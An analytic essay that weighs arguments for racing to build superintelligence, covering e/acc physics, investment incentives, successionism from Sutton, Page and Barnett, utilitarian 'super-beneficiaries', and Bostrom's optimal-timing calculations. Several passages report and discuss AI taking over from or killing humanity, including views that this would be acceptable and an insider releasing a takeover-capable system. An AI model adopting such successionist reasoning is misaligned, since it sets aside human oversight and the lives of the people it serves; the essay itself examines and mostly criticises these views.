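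Which kind of case AI is depends on which deaths it would prevent. Andreessen mentions car crashes, pandemics and friendly fire. Car crashes kill more than a million people a year, so safer driving would be an enormous benefit. But a system that drives a car doesn't need to practise law or design its own successor. Governments could restrict the most general and autonomous systems and leave driving software alone, which is close to what Aguirre proposes. Andreessen could answer that general systems will help people build the specialised ones, or that curing some diseases will require AGI. Either could be true, but then we should count only the deaths that AGI would prevent and safer tools wouldn't.

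It also matters how soon AI would prevent these deaths. In January 2020, Moderna designed its Covid vaccine within days of seeing the virus's genetic sequence, but testing and manufacturing kept it from the public until December. Even a brilliant AI designer would have saved a few days at most, unless it also made the trials faster. For a disease such as Alzheimer's, where scientists still don't know what would work, a better designer might save decades.

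Suppose AI will eventually prevent a million deaths a year, and an extra year of safety testing postpones this by a year. The testing costs a million lives. Since there are about eight billion people, it saves as many lives on average if it reduces the chance of a catastrophe that kills everyone by 1 in 8,000. If AI would prevent all of the roughly 60 million deaths that occur each year, the testing would have to reduce the chance by about 1 in 133. Anyone who thinks there is a 10% chance of catastrophe could easily believe that a year of good testing would do that. Someone who thinks the danger is imaginary will see only the cost. (The philosopher Nick Bostrom has made a much more detailed calculation of when to build superintelligence.)

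Even if disease and an AI catastrophe had the same expected death toll, the two risks may not be equally acceptable. A cancer patient who takes an experimental drug accepts a danger for her own benefit. A healthy twenty-year-old has much less to gain from a medical breakthrough next year, and nobody has asked him whether he accepts a chance of dying in an AI catastrophe. Disease also kills people without anyone deciding to expose them to it, whereas AI developers decide to expose people to the risk of catastrophe.

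Truthdig's *The Madness of the Race to Build Artificial General Intelligence* illustrates this with an imaginary neighbour, Tom, who does chemistry in his flat. Tom says his latest experiment may help to cure cancer but, by his own calculations, has a reasonable chance of blowing up the building. The narrator calls the police. The writer doubts that AGI will kill everyone, but argues that developers who say they might kill us have already given us enough reason to stop them. I think that goes too far. If inspectors found only harmless chemicals, they should give Tom his equipment back, whatever he believes about it. But it seems right that they should inspect the flat before he runs the experiment, and that the possible cure gives Tom no right to decide for the other residents.

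Extinction would also prevent the birth of everyone who might have lived later. Andreessen has more reason than most people to care about this, since he hopes the population will grow to 50 billion or more and eventually spread to other planets.

### What e/acc takes from physics

The manifesto ends with a list of "patron saints" that includes two Twitter accounts from effective accelerationism, @BasedBeffJezos and @bayeslord. The physicist Guillaume Verdon, using the pseudonym Beff Jezos, announced the movement in May 2022, according to The New Atlantis' *Tech Strikes Back*, which welcomes the movement as an overdue corrective to years of gloom in Silicon Valley.

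One of its founding texts, *Notes on e/acc principles and tenets*, begins with thermodynamics. The physicist Jeremy England has proposed that matter driven by an outside source of energy can rearrange itself into forms that absorb and release more of that energy. The notes turn this into a general law, claiming that the universe favours futures in which matter captures more free energy (energy that can do useful work) and converts it into entropy (roughly, a measure of how spread out energy has become). In this account, life does this, intelligent life does it better, and companies and markets do it on a larger scale. The notes conclude that we should speed up the process and follow the "will of the universe".

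The physics is weaker than it sounds. The notes rely on a theorem that compares the chance of a process running forwards with the chance of it running backwards. The theorem explains why a broken egg doesn't reassemble itself, but it doesn't alone show that whichever process uses the most energy is the most likely to happen. Thermodynamics is also mainly about which changes can happen, and much less about how quickly. Chemists need a different theory to predict the speed of a reaction, and they often want it to be slow because fast reactions can explode.

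Even if the physics were right, it would only describe what tends to happen, and we would still need a reason to want it. A forest fire converts stored energy into heat much faster than the trees would have done, but this is no reason to start one. A reader of the notes imagined a doctor who declines to treat a woman's cancer because the universe wants to recycle her nutrients, which doesn't justify letting her die even if he is right about the nutrients.

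A defender could say that a fire soon burns out, while a civilisation can go on capturing energy for billions of years. That is a good reason to prefer civilisation only if we already care how long it lasts or what goes on in it. If we say that we value intelligence or flourishing, those values justify the preference without the physics.

The defender could also return to the inevitability claim and say that resistance is pointless because more intelligent systems will win whatever we do. But the movement asks for our help, which it wouldn't need if the outcome were certain. If activists can affect the outcome, so can people who want to slow AI down.

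The movement also argues from evolution. The notes cite a theorem by the statistician R. A. Fisher, which they summarise as saying that a population's average fitness improves faster when its members vary more in fitness. They infer that governments shouldn't suppress variety, and that many companies trying different things will be better than officials at finding good uses for a new technology. Andreessen makes a similar argument from economics, saying that the people closest to a problem know things that central planners don't.

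For most products this is good advice. A hundred restaurants will discover what people like to eat better than a ministry of food would. But selection works by eliminating failures, and it brings improvement only if others survive. If one restaurant closes, the others learn from its mistakes. There is only one human civilisation, so if an experiment with AI destroyed it, nobody would be left to learn from the mistake.

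Andreessen and the founders of e/acc also want different things. He calls the combination of markets and technology perhaps "the most pro-human thing there is", and insists that the machines work for us. The e/acc notes express no particular allegiance to biological life, and some of their writers want intelligence to move into non-biological forms, an idea that other supporters of AI have taken much further. The notes also claim that we needn't fear a future of clever machines without consciousness, because conscious ones would outcompete them. They give no evidence for this, and if they are wrong, the future they are hurrying towards might contain no conscious beings.

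### The private bet

Citation Needed's *Effective obfuscation* calls e/acc a thin philosophical veneer over the industry's "same old impulses". That may be unfair to people who sincerely believe in it, but investors can want to build AI quickly without such a philosophy. Tom's Hardware reported that Google, Microsoft, Meta and Amazon planned to invest about $725 billion in 2026, 77% more than the year before. Most of this is going into data centres and their chips.

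On an earnings call in July 2024, Google's chief executive, Sundar Pichai, said the risk of underinvesting was dramatically greater than that of overinvesting. He added that the company could find other uses for the equipment if it bought too much. In September 2025, Mark Zuckerberg, the head of Meta, said misspending a couple of hundred billion dollars would be very unfortunate, but he saw more risk in building too slowly and missing superintelligence.

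They were talking about risk to their companies. Pichai has also told Sky News that AI can be very harmful if people deploy it wrongly, and that this keeps him up at night, Truthdig reports. The two remarks don't contradict each other, but only risk to the company has an obvious place in an investment plan.

If a company spends $200 billion on data centres for a 10% chance of a $5 trillion prize, it wins $500 billion on average, for an expected profit of $300 billion. It will probably lose its money, but shareholders who also own many other things can accept that, and venture capitalists routinely do. If the project also has a 20% chance of causing $2 trillion of damage to other people, perhaps through cyberattacks, the expected damage is $400 billion. The project then loses the world $100 billion on average, but the shareholders still expect to gain $300 billion.

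The law could correct some of this by making the company pay for the damage. Aguirre wants strict liability for the most dangerous systems, under which developers would pay for harm even if they had been careful. But a company can't pay out more than it has, and its shareholders normally can't lose more than they invested. If a catastrophe killed everyone, there would be nobody to sue. Investors would die too, which gives them some reason to be careful. But each investor stands to lose only their own life, and may assume that a rival would take the same risk anyway.

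In the legal notice below the manifesto, Andreessen's firm warns investors in its funds that they could lose their entire investment, so they know what risk they are agreeing to. People who might be harmed by a dangerous model get no such warning and no chance to decline.

Andreessen has a good reply, because the calculation leaves out benefits to other people as well as harm. If the company captured only 2% of the value of its AI, a $5 trillion prize would mean $245 trillion for everyone else. A 10% chance of that is worth $24.5 trillion, far more than the $400 billion of damage. On these figures, companies invest too little. So investors may ignore outsiders without going too fast, but their willingness to spend $725 billion is then no evidence that AI is good for the rest of us.

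Competition also makes the bet more attractive than it should be. Suppose four companies each spend $200 billion pursuing a $5 trillion prize that only one can win, and each thinks it has a 10% chance. Together, their estimates imply a 40% chance that one of them wins. If the true chance that any of them wins is 10%, they will spend $800 billion to win $500 billion on average. Each may still continue because it fears losing its existing business to a rival that succeeds.

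### Where the ideas came from

Timnit Gebru, a computer scientist, and Émile Torres, a philosopher, think money alone doesn't explain why so many people want AGI. In a 2024 paper, they trace the goal to a group of overlapping movements that they call TESCREAL. The acronym stands for transhumanism, extropianism, singularitarianism, cosmism, rationalism, effective altruism and longtermism. Roughly, the first four hope to transform humanity through technology, and the last three are about thinking clearly, doing the most good and protecting the distant future.

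They argue that the values behind much of this go back to the eugenics movement of the twentieth century, whose members wanted to improve humanity by controlling who had children. In their view, attitudes such as racism and ableism survive in the movement to build AGI and lead to systems that harm marginalised groups and concentrate power. They say developers use words like "safety" and "benefiting humanity" to avoid accountability. They would rather have researchers work on defined tasks, for which they can develop safety procedures.

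Ozy Brennan, in *The "TESCREAL" Bungle*, asks whether the label is informative. You can't infer from it whether someone wants to speed AI up or stop it. Yudkowsky, a leading rationalist, wants to shut down the development of advanced AI, and many effective altruists also worry about extinction. Others the label covers can't wait for AGI.

A belief is not false just because the wrong people held it first. Fisher, whose theorem the founders of e/acc borrowed, was a committed eugenicist, but biologists rightly judge the theorem by its mathematics and assumptions. Similarly, if AI will save a million lives a year, it will do so regardless of which Victorian or Californian ideas inspired the people who built it.

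The history can still be useful as a warning. People who rank human beings by intelligence may also assume that more intelligence is always better, or that the cleverest should decide what benefits everyone else. Gebru and Torres also claim that discriminatory attitudes are harming people now, which would matter just as much if the movement had no history. Researchers can test that claim by looking at who builds the systems and whom the systems hurt. The proposal to build systems for defined tasks doesn't depend on the history either, and such systems could prevent many of the car crashes Andreessen wants AI to prevent.

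### Deep hype

Other critics examine how promises attract money. *Deep Hype in Artificial General Intelligence* (Belsunces Gonçalves, 2025) distinguishes deep hype from ordinary hype, which surrounds a product that soon arrives and either works or disappoints people. Deep hype promises to transform civilisation at some undefined time in the future, so investors can hardly check the promise and may go on believing it for years.

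The paper lists nine kinds of uncertainty that help to keep this going. Four are about what AGI is, what it will do, when it will come and how it will make money. The other five are about its consequences for government, the economy, international rivalry, human survival and ethics. A company that promises AGI can change the definition, the use or the date, whereas a company that promises a new form of insulin has to produce insulin. Warnings of disaster can also help, because a technology that might end the world must be powerful, and those who warn about it can present themselves as its responsible guardians.

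This helps to explain how OpenAI could raise up to $40 billion in a single round in April 2025, then the largest ever for a private technology company, without any agreement on what it was trying to build. But the paper interprets selected statements and doesn't measure how much money the promises brought in. Investors could also see that ChatGPT had a huge number of users and that larger models kept improving. The paper concedes that these successes made the promises more believable, yet describes AGI as almost entirely speculative and not technically feasible. That was a strong claim in 2025, and rapid progress since then has made it harder to defend.

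Some of the promises are also easier to check than we would expect from the theory. Shane Legg estimated in 2011 that there was a 50% chance of AGI by 2028, and Demis Hassabis said in 2025 that it would begin to happen in 2030. If 2030 passes without anything most people would call AGI, Hassabis will have been wrong, but Legg not clearly so, because he gave it only even odds.

Belsunces Gonçalves treats Andreessen's remark about murder as an example of longtermism, the view that protecting the distant future should be a central moral concern. This looks like a misreading, because Andreessen is talking about people who will soon die in car crashes and pandemics, and he lists "existential risk" among the bad ideas he opposes. A longtermist who believed that a ten-year delay would make extinction much less likely would probably accept the delay, because so many people could live in the future.

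Still, hype is a problem for Andreessen's argument even if AGI arrives on schedule, because a technology can be useful while the promises about it are wildly wrong. In the 1840s, British investors lost fortunes on railway shares after promoters promised far more than the lines could earn, though the country got thousands of miles of track that people went on using. To show that a particular delay kills more people than it saves, Andreessen would need a reasonable estimate of what AI will do and when, and many of the people who make such estimates are trying to raise money.

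## Sutton, Page and the wish for AI to succeed humanity

Andreessen insists that the machines will work for us. The computer scientist Richard Sutton expects AI or AI-enhanced people to take over from us, and thinks we should be proud of that.

Sutton helped create reinforcement learning, in which a program learns by trial and error from rewards, and he shared a Turing Award, the most prestigious prize in computing. He is also probably the most eminent supporter of successionism, the view that it would be acceptable or good for AI to replace humanity. Most reasons for building AI appeal to what it would do for people, so they fail if no people are left. A successionist has to think that greater intelligence, or something that comes with it, is good whoever has it.

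### Sutton's case for succession

In a 2015 talk, Sutton asked his audience to imagine that AIs stop cooperating, take over and kill everyone. "Is it so bad", he asked, that humans are not the final form of intelligent life? *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* quotes the passage. The date comes from *Can Humanity Survive AI*, pelayoarbues's notes on a magazine article.

In 2022 Sutton said that the prize was to understand intelligence well enough to create beings of greater intelligence, or to become them, according to Amii, the Alberta institute he advises. The next year he argued that treating powerful AI systems as slaves would be unethical and that humans should not resist their rise, according to the Schwartz Reisman Institute's *What is the future of AI alignment?* He later asked a Wall Street Journal writer whether parents would want a button to turn off a child who did the wrong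 thing. In the same interview he said that human extinction would be OK if we were really "holding the universe back", according to Landymore's *Top AI Industry Figures Secretly Hoping AI Will Wipe Out Humankind*. He did not say that we were holding it back.

Sutton explained his view most fully in September 2025, in an interview with the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel. He said that no government or organisation speaks for all of humanity, and that there is no consensus about how to run the world. He also said that researchers will eventually figure out how intelligence works and won't stop at the human level, and that the most intelligent things will gain resources and power over time. He concluded that succession to AI, or to enhanced humans, is inevitable.

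The first and last steps are the weakest. Countries have limited weapons without agreeing on how to run the world, and they could do the same with superintelligence. Intelligence doesn't reliably bring power. Physicists rarely run countries, and parents give up years of sleep and money for babies who are far less intelligent than they are. An AI far cleverer than us could probably gain power if it tried, but whether it tries depends partly on how people build it. The conclusion also covers very different futures, including one where nobody has to die because people gradually add AI to their own minds, though their descendants may be strange to us.

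Even if succession is coming, Sutton needs a further argument for welcoming it. He asks us to stop thinking as humans and take "the point of view of the universe". From there he sees four great stages: stars, planets, life and now designed beings. In his view, plants and animals copy themselves without understanding how they work, whereas we will understand the minds we design and can improve them deliberately. In *The future of AI*, a talk at a mathematics institute in Los Angeles, Sutton (2026) called AI the "inevitable next big step in the development of the universe".

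Current AI fits this story badly. Developers train large models on enormous datasets and understand rather little of what goes on inside them, so in that respect the models are more like children than like bridges. A later stage also isn't necessarily better. Planets came after stars, but that doesn't make them better than stars.

When Patel pressed him, Sutton gave more ordinary reasons. He thinks the present state of the world is pretty bad, so he is open to change. Patel replied that the Bolshevik Revolution was also change, and that he would want to know what kind of change it would be. Sutton warned against humans feeling entitled because they were here first, and called it "kind of aggressive" to insist that the future go the way one wants. But anyone who builds a successor to humanity is also deciding how the future will go for everybody. Sutton himself said later in the interview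 that it was very important for change to be "voluntary rather than imposed on people", yet it is hard to think of a less voluntary change than the one he asked his audience to imagine in 2015.

Money is unlikely to explain these views. Sutton held them for a decade while working mainly as a researcher, and he describes philosophy as just a hobby, according to BetaKit's *Richard Sutton warns against “centralized control” of AI regulation based on fear*. He now has a commercial interest in them, however, because he and a former student have founded Oak Lab, which aims to build a mind that keeps learning from its own experience (Sequoia Capital's *Rich Sutton and Khurram Javed*). Sutton has said that the people and organisations stoking fear of AI benefit from it (the Shanghai government's *AI fear exaggerated*, 2025), but the founder of an AI company can also benefit from reassuring people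 about AI.

### What Page reportedly told Musk

Google co-founder Larry Page was in a better position to act on such views, because he was running the company when it bought DeepMind. But the accounts of what he thinks come from other people.

Musk testified in 2026, at the trial of his suit against OpenAI, that he had asked Page what would happen if AI wiped out all humans. He said Page replied that this would be fine so long as AI survived, then called him a "speciesist" for caring more about humans, according to The Indian Express' *Elon Musk says OpenAI abandoned ‘charity’ mission*. The philosopher Peter Singer popularized the word, which describes someone who gives a being's interests less weight merely because of its species. Gold, Delouya and Maruf (2026) also report the insult in *Takeaways from day 1 of the Elon Musk and Sam Altman trial*, and asked Google for comment.

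Musk had an interest in telling this story because it helped him present OpenAI as a public-spirited answer to Google. He testified that OpenAI exists because Page called him a speciesist. That probably oversimplifies his motives, since his 2016 email about DeepMind was about control, not Page's opinion of humans.

Musk is not the only witness, however. The physicist Max Tegmark wrote in his book *Life 3.0* that at Musk's birthday party in 2015 Page called digital life "the natural and desirable next step" in cosmic evolution, as Landymore notes. Tegmark published this in 2017, long before the lawsuit, though Musk had helped to fund the institute Tegmark runs. Page sounds milder in a press account quoted in *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. There he predicts that humans will merge with intelligent machines and that many kinds of intelligence will compete, with the best one winning, while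 Musk says that the machines will destroy humanity.

Page very likely thought that digital minds would be worthy heirs to humanity, but it is much less certain that he said he wouldn't mind if they killed everyone.

### Two routes to the same conclusion

Some successionists value intelligence or complexity as an end in itself. Sutton seems to be one of them, as do some supporters of e/acc. Other successionists value wellbeing and expect AI to have far more of it than we do.

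These two groups would disagree about most possible futures. A galaxy of brilliant machines that feel nothing might delight the first group, but the second would think it no better than a galaxy of rocks. The second group would prefer a vast number of simple minds in constant bliss, which the first would find dull. Sutton's phrase about the universe fits either position. Henry Sidgwick, a Victorian utilitarian, used it to say that, from that point of view, one individual's good matters no more than any other's.

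The second route begins with total utilitarianism, the view that we should produce the largest possible sum of wellbeing, counting every being that can feel. In *Sharing the World with Digital Minds*, the philosophers Carl Shulman and Nick Bostrom discuss "super-beneficiaries", beings that get much more wellbeing than humans do from the same resources. AI Frontiers' *Suicidal Compassion* (2026), an essay hostile to the idea, points out that critics of utilitarianism already called such a being a "utility monster". They invented it to show that the theory must be wrong, since it would require us to give the monster everything.

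Software could become a super-beneficiary in several ways. People can copy a program in minutes, whereas a child takes nine months to gestate and about two decades to grow up. A digital mind might run faster than a brain and so fit many years of experience into one. It might also feel more intense pleasure. Suppose the energy that keeps one person alive could run a hundred digital minds, each experiencing ten years per calendar year and each twice as happy as the person. The same energy would then produce 100 × 10 × 2 = 2,000 times as much wellbeing. If energy were scarce, a total utilitarian would have to give it to the digital minds.

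Shulman and Bostrom describe a compromise in which humans get 0.01% of resources and super-beneficiaries get 99.99%, rather than everything. AI Frontiers compares this to keeping humans in a terrarium, which is a bit unfair, because 0.01% of an enormous total can be a lot. If digital minds made the economy a million times larger, the human share would be a hundred times everything people have now. Someone who cares only about total wellbeing would get nearly all they wanted, and so would someone who cares only that humans live well. A person who is unsure which view is right therefore has good reason to like the compromise.

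The compromise's weak point is enforcement, because humans would own 0.01% of a world run by far more capable beings and would depend on those beings to honour the agreement. AI Frontiers adds that, without the compromise, a utilitarian forced to choose between humans and blissful AIs would almost certainly choose the AIs.

### Is the case for delay just speciesism?

Matthew Barnett, a co-founder of Mechanize, argues from utilitarian impartiality against those who want to slow AI down. Many effective altruists argue that extinction would destroy an immense future, while a delay would only postpone it slightly, so even a small reduction in the risk is worth a long delay. Barnett thinks this reasoning works for asteroids but not for AI, because a large enough asteroid could leave nobody to build a civilisation, while AIs that wiped us out could go on to build one across the galaxy. Unless their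 civilisation was worth much less than the one we would have built, most of the future's value would survive.

He thinks people who argue for delay seldom give evidence that an AI civilisation would be worth less than a human one. He concludes that their case rests on a preference for humans as a species. He also compares replacement by AI to the way each generation dies and leaves the world to the next.

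Barnett says extinction would be a disaster for everyone alive at the time. But a delay would also deprive those people of medicines, so he thinks anyone who puts the risk of extinction below about 15% may be better off if AI comes sooner.

The comparison with generations leaves out how the older generation dies. Parents usually choose to have children, and the children don't usually kill them. If a hospital painlessly killed a healthy man and spent the savings on raising a happier one, total wellbeing might rise, but the killing would still be murder. Barnett could fairly reply that he is criticising utilitarians, who have to add up total wellbeing, but most people who want delay are not total utilitarians. They can say that no company may gamble with the lives of people who haven't agreed to it. This objection would not apply if people chose, over several centuries, to have fewer children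 and leave more and more to AI.

People who fear extinction may also be afraid for particular people rather than for humanity as a category. In a passage reprinted in *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, Yudkowsky points out that the extinction of humanity includes the death of your friends, your family and yourself, yet people who would never hurt a child discuss it with perfect calm. Barnett shares this concern for existing people. But existing people also care about what happens after they die to their grandchildren, languages and cities, and they don't regard a more impressive civilisation as a substitute.

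Bernard Williams, who invented George the chemist, defended something like this in a late lecture, *The Human Prejudice*. He imagined wise and well-meaning aliens who decide that the world would be better without us. If some humans were persuaded and wanted to help, he thought, the only question left would be which side they were on. Loyalty is a dangerous principle, since people have used it to excuse cruelty to outsiders, but refusing to die for a being that doesn't yet exist is not cruel to that being.

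One can also answer Barnett on utilitarian terms. If the machines felt nothing, replacing us with them would destroy everything a utilitarian cares about. AI Frontiers notes early evidence that models behave as if they feel pain and pleasure, but developers train models on human writing, which is full of descriptions of both, so we would expect such behaviour whether or not the models feel anything.

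The machines' aims matter too. Forethought's *No Easy Eutopia* compares reaching a near-best future to sailing to an uninhabited island. If the island is large, many different civilisations will reach it. If it is small, AIs with slightly wrong aims will miss it, although humans might too.

Barnett says we know so little about an AI civilisation that it could as easily be better than ours as worse, and that we should suspend judgement. But if AIs killed eight billion people to gain control, that would be some evidence that their aims were bad. Suspending judgement is also a reason to wait, because people can end a delay whenever they like but can't reverse an extinction. If the future could last a billion years, a ten-year delay would lose a hundred-millionth of it. If those ten years gave us a 1% chance of learning how to make the whole future 1% better, the expected gain would be ten thousand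 times the loss.

Calculations like this will justify almost any delay, which is a reason to distrust them, and they give almost no weight to the patients who would die in the meantime. But they provide a utilitarian case for delay that does not depend on favoring humans.

### The charge against utilitarians at AI companies

AI Frontiers argues that utilitarians inside AI companies endanger humanity, and that the American public should see their influence as a "severe insider threat". The essay suggests that it may make sense for the government to block that influence once AI can do more of the research.

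The numbers in the essay come from Andrew Critch, a researcher at Berkeley. He estimates that about 5% of AI professionals would accept human extinction because they think AI will be fitter for survival, and that about 10% are comfortable with it because they think AI will be morally superior. The essay mentions no survey behind these estimates. It also treats the 10% as utilitarians, but someone who thinks morality is about keeping promises and telling the truth could also believe that machines will be better at it than we are. Landymore reports that Jaron Lanier, a pioneer of virtual reality and a critic of Silicon Valley, told the Wall Street Journal that the AI researchers who hold such views are few but have great influence.

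The essay's evidence against particular people is mostly their ties to effective altruism, including who once shared a house and who married whom. These ties are poor evidence of what anyone would do to the human race. AI Frontiers concedes that perhaps none of the people it names would endorse extinction. The essay's concern is a harder choice, which an employee would face if the public voted to keep humans in charge of everything. A utilitarian employee might decide that this would deprive future AIs of too much happiness, and release a system that can take over.

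That is possible, but the quotations in the essay don't show that anyone is planning it. One philosopher it cites wants to hand control to "philosophically reflective AIs". Another wrote that a human takeover might be worse than an AI takeover, but the essay admits he was comparing AI with a single human ruler, not with democracy.

Barnett's complaint is also a problem for the AI Frontiers essay. He criticises effective altruists because so many of them want to slow AI down to save humanity. If he is right about them, the people the essay warns about most already act as though they prefer humans, whatever their theory implies. A defender of the essay could answer that they would act differently if they had to choose between humans and AI, and nobody can test that yet.

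Screening researchers for their moral philosophy would also punish people for their opinions, as Oppenheimer's hearing did. It would be better to prevent any employee from releasing a dangerous model alone, which would protect against spies and carelessness as well.

As an alternative to utilitarianism, the essay proposes "Eigenism", the view that we should weight other people's wellbeing by how closely we are connected to them. This explains why a mother may save her own child first, but it gives an engineer in California less reason to care about farmers in Kenya, whom his work may also endanger. Eigenism also doesn't clearly exclude successionism. Sutton told Patel that we can choose whether to regard AIs as our offspring, and an Eigenist who chose to do so would have to care about them a great deal.

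### Whether general intelligence has proved its worth

Sutton expects the most intelligent beings to prevail, and Critch's 5% reportedly think AI will be fitter for survival than we are. Both assume that intelligence is a good way to survive. Klotz (2026), in *Smart Enough to Go Extinct?*, argues that the evidence from evolution doesn't establish this. He separates three questions that people often confuse: whether general intelligence helps a species last, whether it is useful for other purposes, and whether it is good in itself. Most of his evidence concerns the first.

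Our species is about 300,000 years old. Horseshoe crabs have been around for more than 450 million years, roughly 1,500 times as long, and cyanobacteria for billions. When an asteroid killed the dinosaurs, the survivors tended to be small animals that ate many different things and lived in burrows or water. Mammals evolved larger brains afterwards, as they spread into the places the dinosaurs had left. Birds with bigger brains are less likely to die young, but larger-brained mammal species are at greater risk of extinction because they have longer pregnancies and smaller litters.

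Klotz thinks general intelligence may also be the only survival strategy that creates threats to the species that uses it. Humans took about 290,000 years to invent farming and another 10,000 to invent nuclear weapons. He argues that the ability to change the world always exceeds the ability to predict the results, so even an AI with exactly the aims we intended would face the same danger.

Some of these comparisons are unfair. Horseshoe crabs and sharks are whole groups of species, while *Homo sapiens* is one, and a typical mammal species lasts only around a million years. Klotz admits that we see only the simple lineages that happened to survive. Unintelligent life can endanger itself too. Some geologists think the oxygen that cyanobacteria released set off an ice age that covered most of the planet. And only intelligence could stop an asteroid. Klotz calls this the most compelling objection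 and replies that no species has yet prevented its own extinction. That is true, but in 2022 NASA changed a small asteroid's orbit by deliberately crashing a spacecraft into it.

His more modest conclusion holds despite these objections. We have only one example of a generally intelligent species, and it is very young and has already built weapons that might destroy it, so we can't infer that intelligence wins in the end.

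This objection is weaker against people who value intelligence for its own sake. Sutton could say that a short period of understanding is better than 450 million years of crabs, and Klotz accepts that understanding, beauty and moral reasoning may be valuable however long they last. The objection is stronger against the utilitarian argument, because its enormous totals of happiness assume that blissful machines will flourish for millions of years. If general intelligence tends to destroy those who have it within a few thousand years, most of that happiness will never exist.

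Sutton compares AIs to children we should be proud of. Klotz uses the same comparison to ask what we would owe them. He says good parents want their children to have good lives, not just to be useful. If AIs can suffer, and their intelligence makes them likely to destroy themselves, creating them may wrong them as well as us.

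## Bostrom's calculation of when to build superintelligence

The philosopher Nick Bostrom introduced many people to the idea that superintelligence could wipe out humanity. He still thinks it could, but he now argues that people alive today may have good reason to take the risk. Unlike the successionists, he wants superintelligence for what it would do for us, above all for our health.

Bostrom (2026), in *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, compares building AI to a risky operation for severe heart disease, rejecting the common comparison to Russian roulette. The patient may die on the operating table, but without the operation the disease will kill her. He thinks humanity is in a similar position, because about 170,000 people die every day and nearly everyone now alive will be dead within a century unless medicine improves enormously.

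Bostrom counts only the interests of people who already exist, an approach philosophers call a person-affecting view. He leaves future generations for later work and sets aside what he calls arcane matters, such as the moral status of digital minds.

### Launching now or never

Bostrom first compares launching superintelligence immediately with never launching it. He assumes that people now have 40 years left on average, since global life expectancy is roughly 73 and half the world is younger than about 30. He also assumes that if the launch goes well, medicine could hold everyone's risk of death at about 0.07% a year, the risk for a healthy 20-year-old in a rich country. People would then live for about another 1,400 years on average (1/0.0007).

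Let *x* be the chance that the launch kills everyone at once. Launching gives people 1,400 years with probability 1 − *x* and nothing otherwise, so it raises their life expectancy if

(1 − *x*) × 1,400 > 40.

This holds whenever *x* is below 1 − 40/1,400, or about 97%. If superintelligence couldn't cure ageing and added only 20 years to people's lives, the limit would be 1 − 40/60, about 33%.

The 97% figure means only that launching superintelligence at any lower risk is better than never launching it. Few people propose never launching it, and Bostrom notes that even Yudkowsky and Soares seem to want superintelligence eventually. The figure doesn't show that developers may accept such a risk, because waiting may be better than launching now, just as a patient who would rather have a dangerous operation than none may still do better to wait for a more skilful surgeon.

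### What a delay costs

Suppose that launching today has a 20% chance of killing everyone, so 80% of people survive on average. Suppose also that ten years of safety research would cut the risk to 5%. At present death rates, about 7% of the people now alive would die during those ten years. The other 93% would face the 5% risk, so about 88% of people would survive on average (0.93 × 0.95). Waiting would therefore save nearly 700 million more people on average than launching today, even though a 20% risk is far below the 97% limit.

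In Bostrom's own model, however, launching immediately would be better in this example. He converts the 40 remaining years into a constant death rate of 1/40, or 2.5% a year. At that rate, 22% of people would die within ten years, and only 74% would survive both the wait and the launch, compared with 80% if the launch were immediate.

The model balances two yearly changes. Waiting kills some people who would have lived to see the launch, but it also gives researchers time to make the launch safer. If *d* is the yearly death rate now, *s* the death rate after a successful launch, and *r* the rate at which safety work shrinks the risk, the best time to launch is when the risk has fallen to

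(*d* − *s*)/(*d* + *r*).

If safety work removes a tenth of the remaining risk each year, *r* is about 0.105 and the target is about 18.6%. Someone who starts at 20% should therefore wait only eight months. In the first year, waiting would lower the risk by 2 percentage points, but 2.5% of people would die during that year, which would reduce survival by about 2 points, so there is almost nothing to gain.

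But most people are young and will die decades from now, so the real death rate is under 1% a year. With *d* at 1%, the same formula gives a target of about 8% and lengthens the wait from eight months to more than eight years. The correction matters less when safety improves quickly. If researchers could halve the risk every year, the best wait would rise from 2.6 years to about four.

Bostrom presents the constant death rate as a simplification and advises readers not to fixate on particular numbers. In the copy of *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* on his website, he calls it "clear" that our life expectancy is higher if superintelligence comes reasonably soon. The copy he posted for discussion has "plausible" instead, which fits the evidence better.

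### Discounting, quality of life and safety progress

Bostrom then adjusts the model for people who care less about a year of life the further off it is. If each year counts for 3% less than the year before, 1,400 expected years are worth about 33 of today's years, and the 40 years we already expect are worth about 18. The limit for launching now rather than never drops from 97% to 1 − 18/33, or about 44%. The 97% figure, the most quoted in the paper, therefore depends on valuing a year of life a thousand years from now as much as next year.

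If life after a successful launch were twice as good, the limit with 3% discounting would rise to about 72%. When the improvement is very large, discounting becomes a reason to hurry, because impatient people want the better life to begin soon.

Bostrom also allows for risk aversion. Few people would accept a coin flip that either doubled their remaining life or killed them immediately, which suggests that an extra century is worth less to someone who already has ten. The table shows how long it is best to wait in his model when the risk starts at 20%. Each column adds an assumption to those in the column before it.

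| Yearly cut in risk | Years of life only | With 3% discounting | Life also twice as good | Also averse to risk |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | none | none | none | 4 days |
| 10% | 8 months | 2.6 years | none | 1.1 years |
| 50% | 2.6 years | 2.6 years | 1.9 years | 2.3 years |
| 90% | 1.3 years | 1.3 years | 1.1 years | 1.2 years |

In Bostrom's model, the optimal wait is longest when safety progress is moderate. If progress is very slow, waiting achieves little while people keep dying, and if it is very fast, the safety work is soon finished. With no progress and no discounting, launching immediately is optimal even at a 95% risk of catastrophe, because a 5% chance of living 1,400 years is worth 70 years on average, compared with the 40 we expect without superintelligence.

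Safety research probably won't progress at a steady rate. Bostrom expects a burst of progress once AGI exists and researchers can experiment on the real system, followed by diminishing returns. He therefore suggests moving quickly until AGI is possible and then pausing for months or a few years before deploying it widely, which he sums up as "swift to harbor, slow to berth". This plan assumes that the burst will come. If it doesn't, developers will have hurried through years they could have spent on safety, and they will have to stop just when the product is most valuable.

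He also lists many ways a pause could backfire. Work might move to less careful countries or into secret military programmes, or a temporary ban might become permanent. For these reasons he says the analysis doesn't by itself support any particular policy.

### The people who are left out

Bostrom's choice to count only existing people surprised many readers, because his earlier work helped found longtermism, on which even a long delay is worth accepting to lower the risk of extinction. *A simple model of AGI deployment risk* (Binder, 2021) weighs the danger of launching superintelligence against the other dangers humanity faces while it waits. Binder was surprised by how easily a risk of a few percent could be a rational gamble for humanity. He also found that selfish people who value their own survival should accept more risk than that, as Bostrom's calculation would lead us to expect.

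In *Full speed ahead!*, Häggström complains that Bostrom can promote haste and then, when challenged, say he was only exploring one moral view. Bostrom's defence, in the online discussion of the paper, is that he doesn't hold the person-affecting view all things considered. He thinks it may be part of the right view, and that it makes sense to study a complicated moral question one piece at a time.

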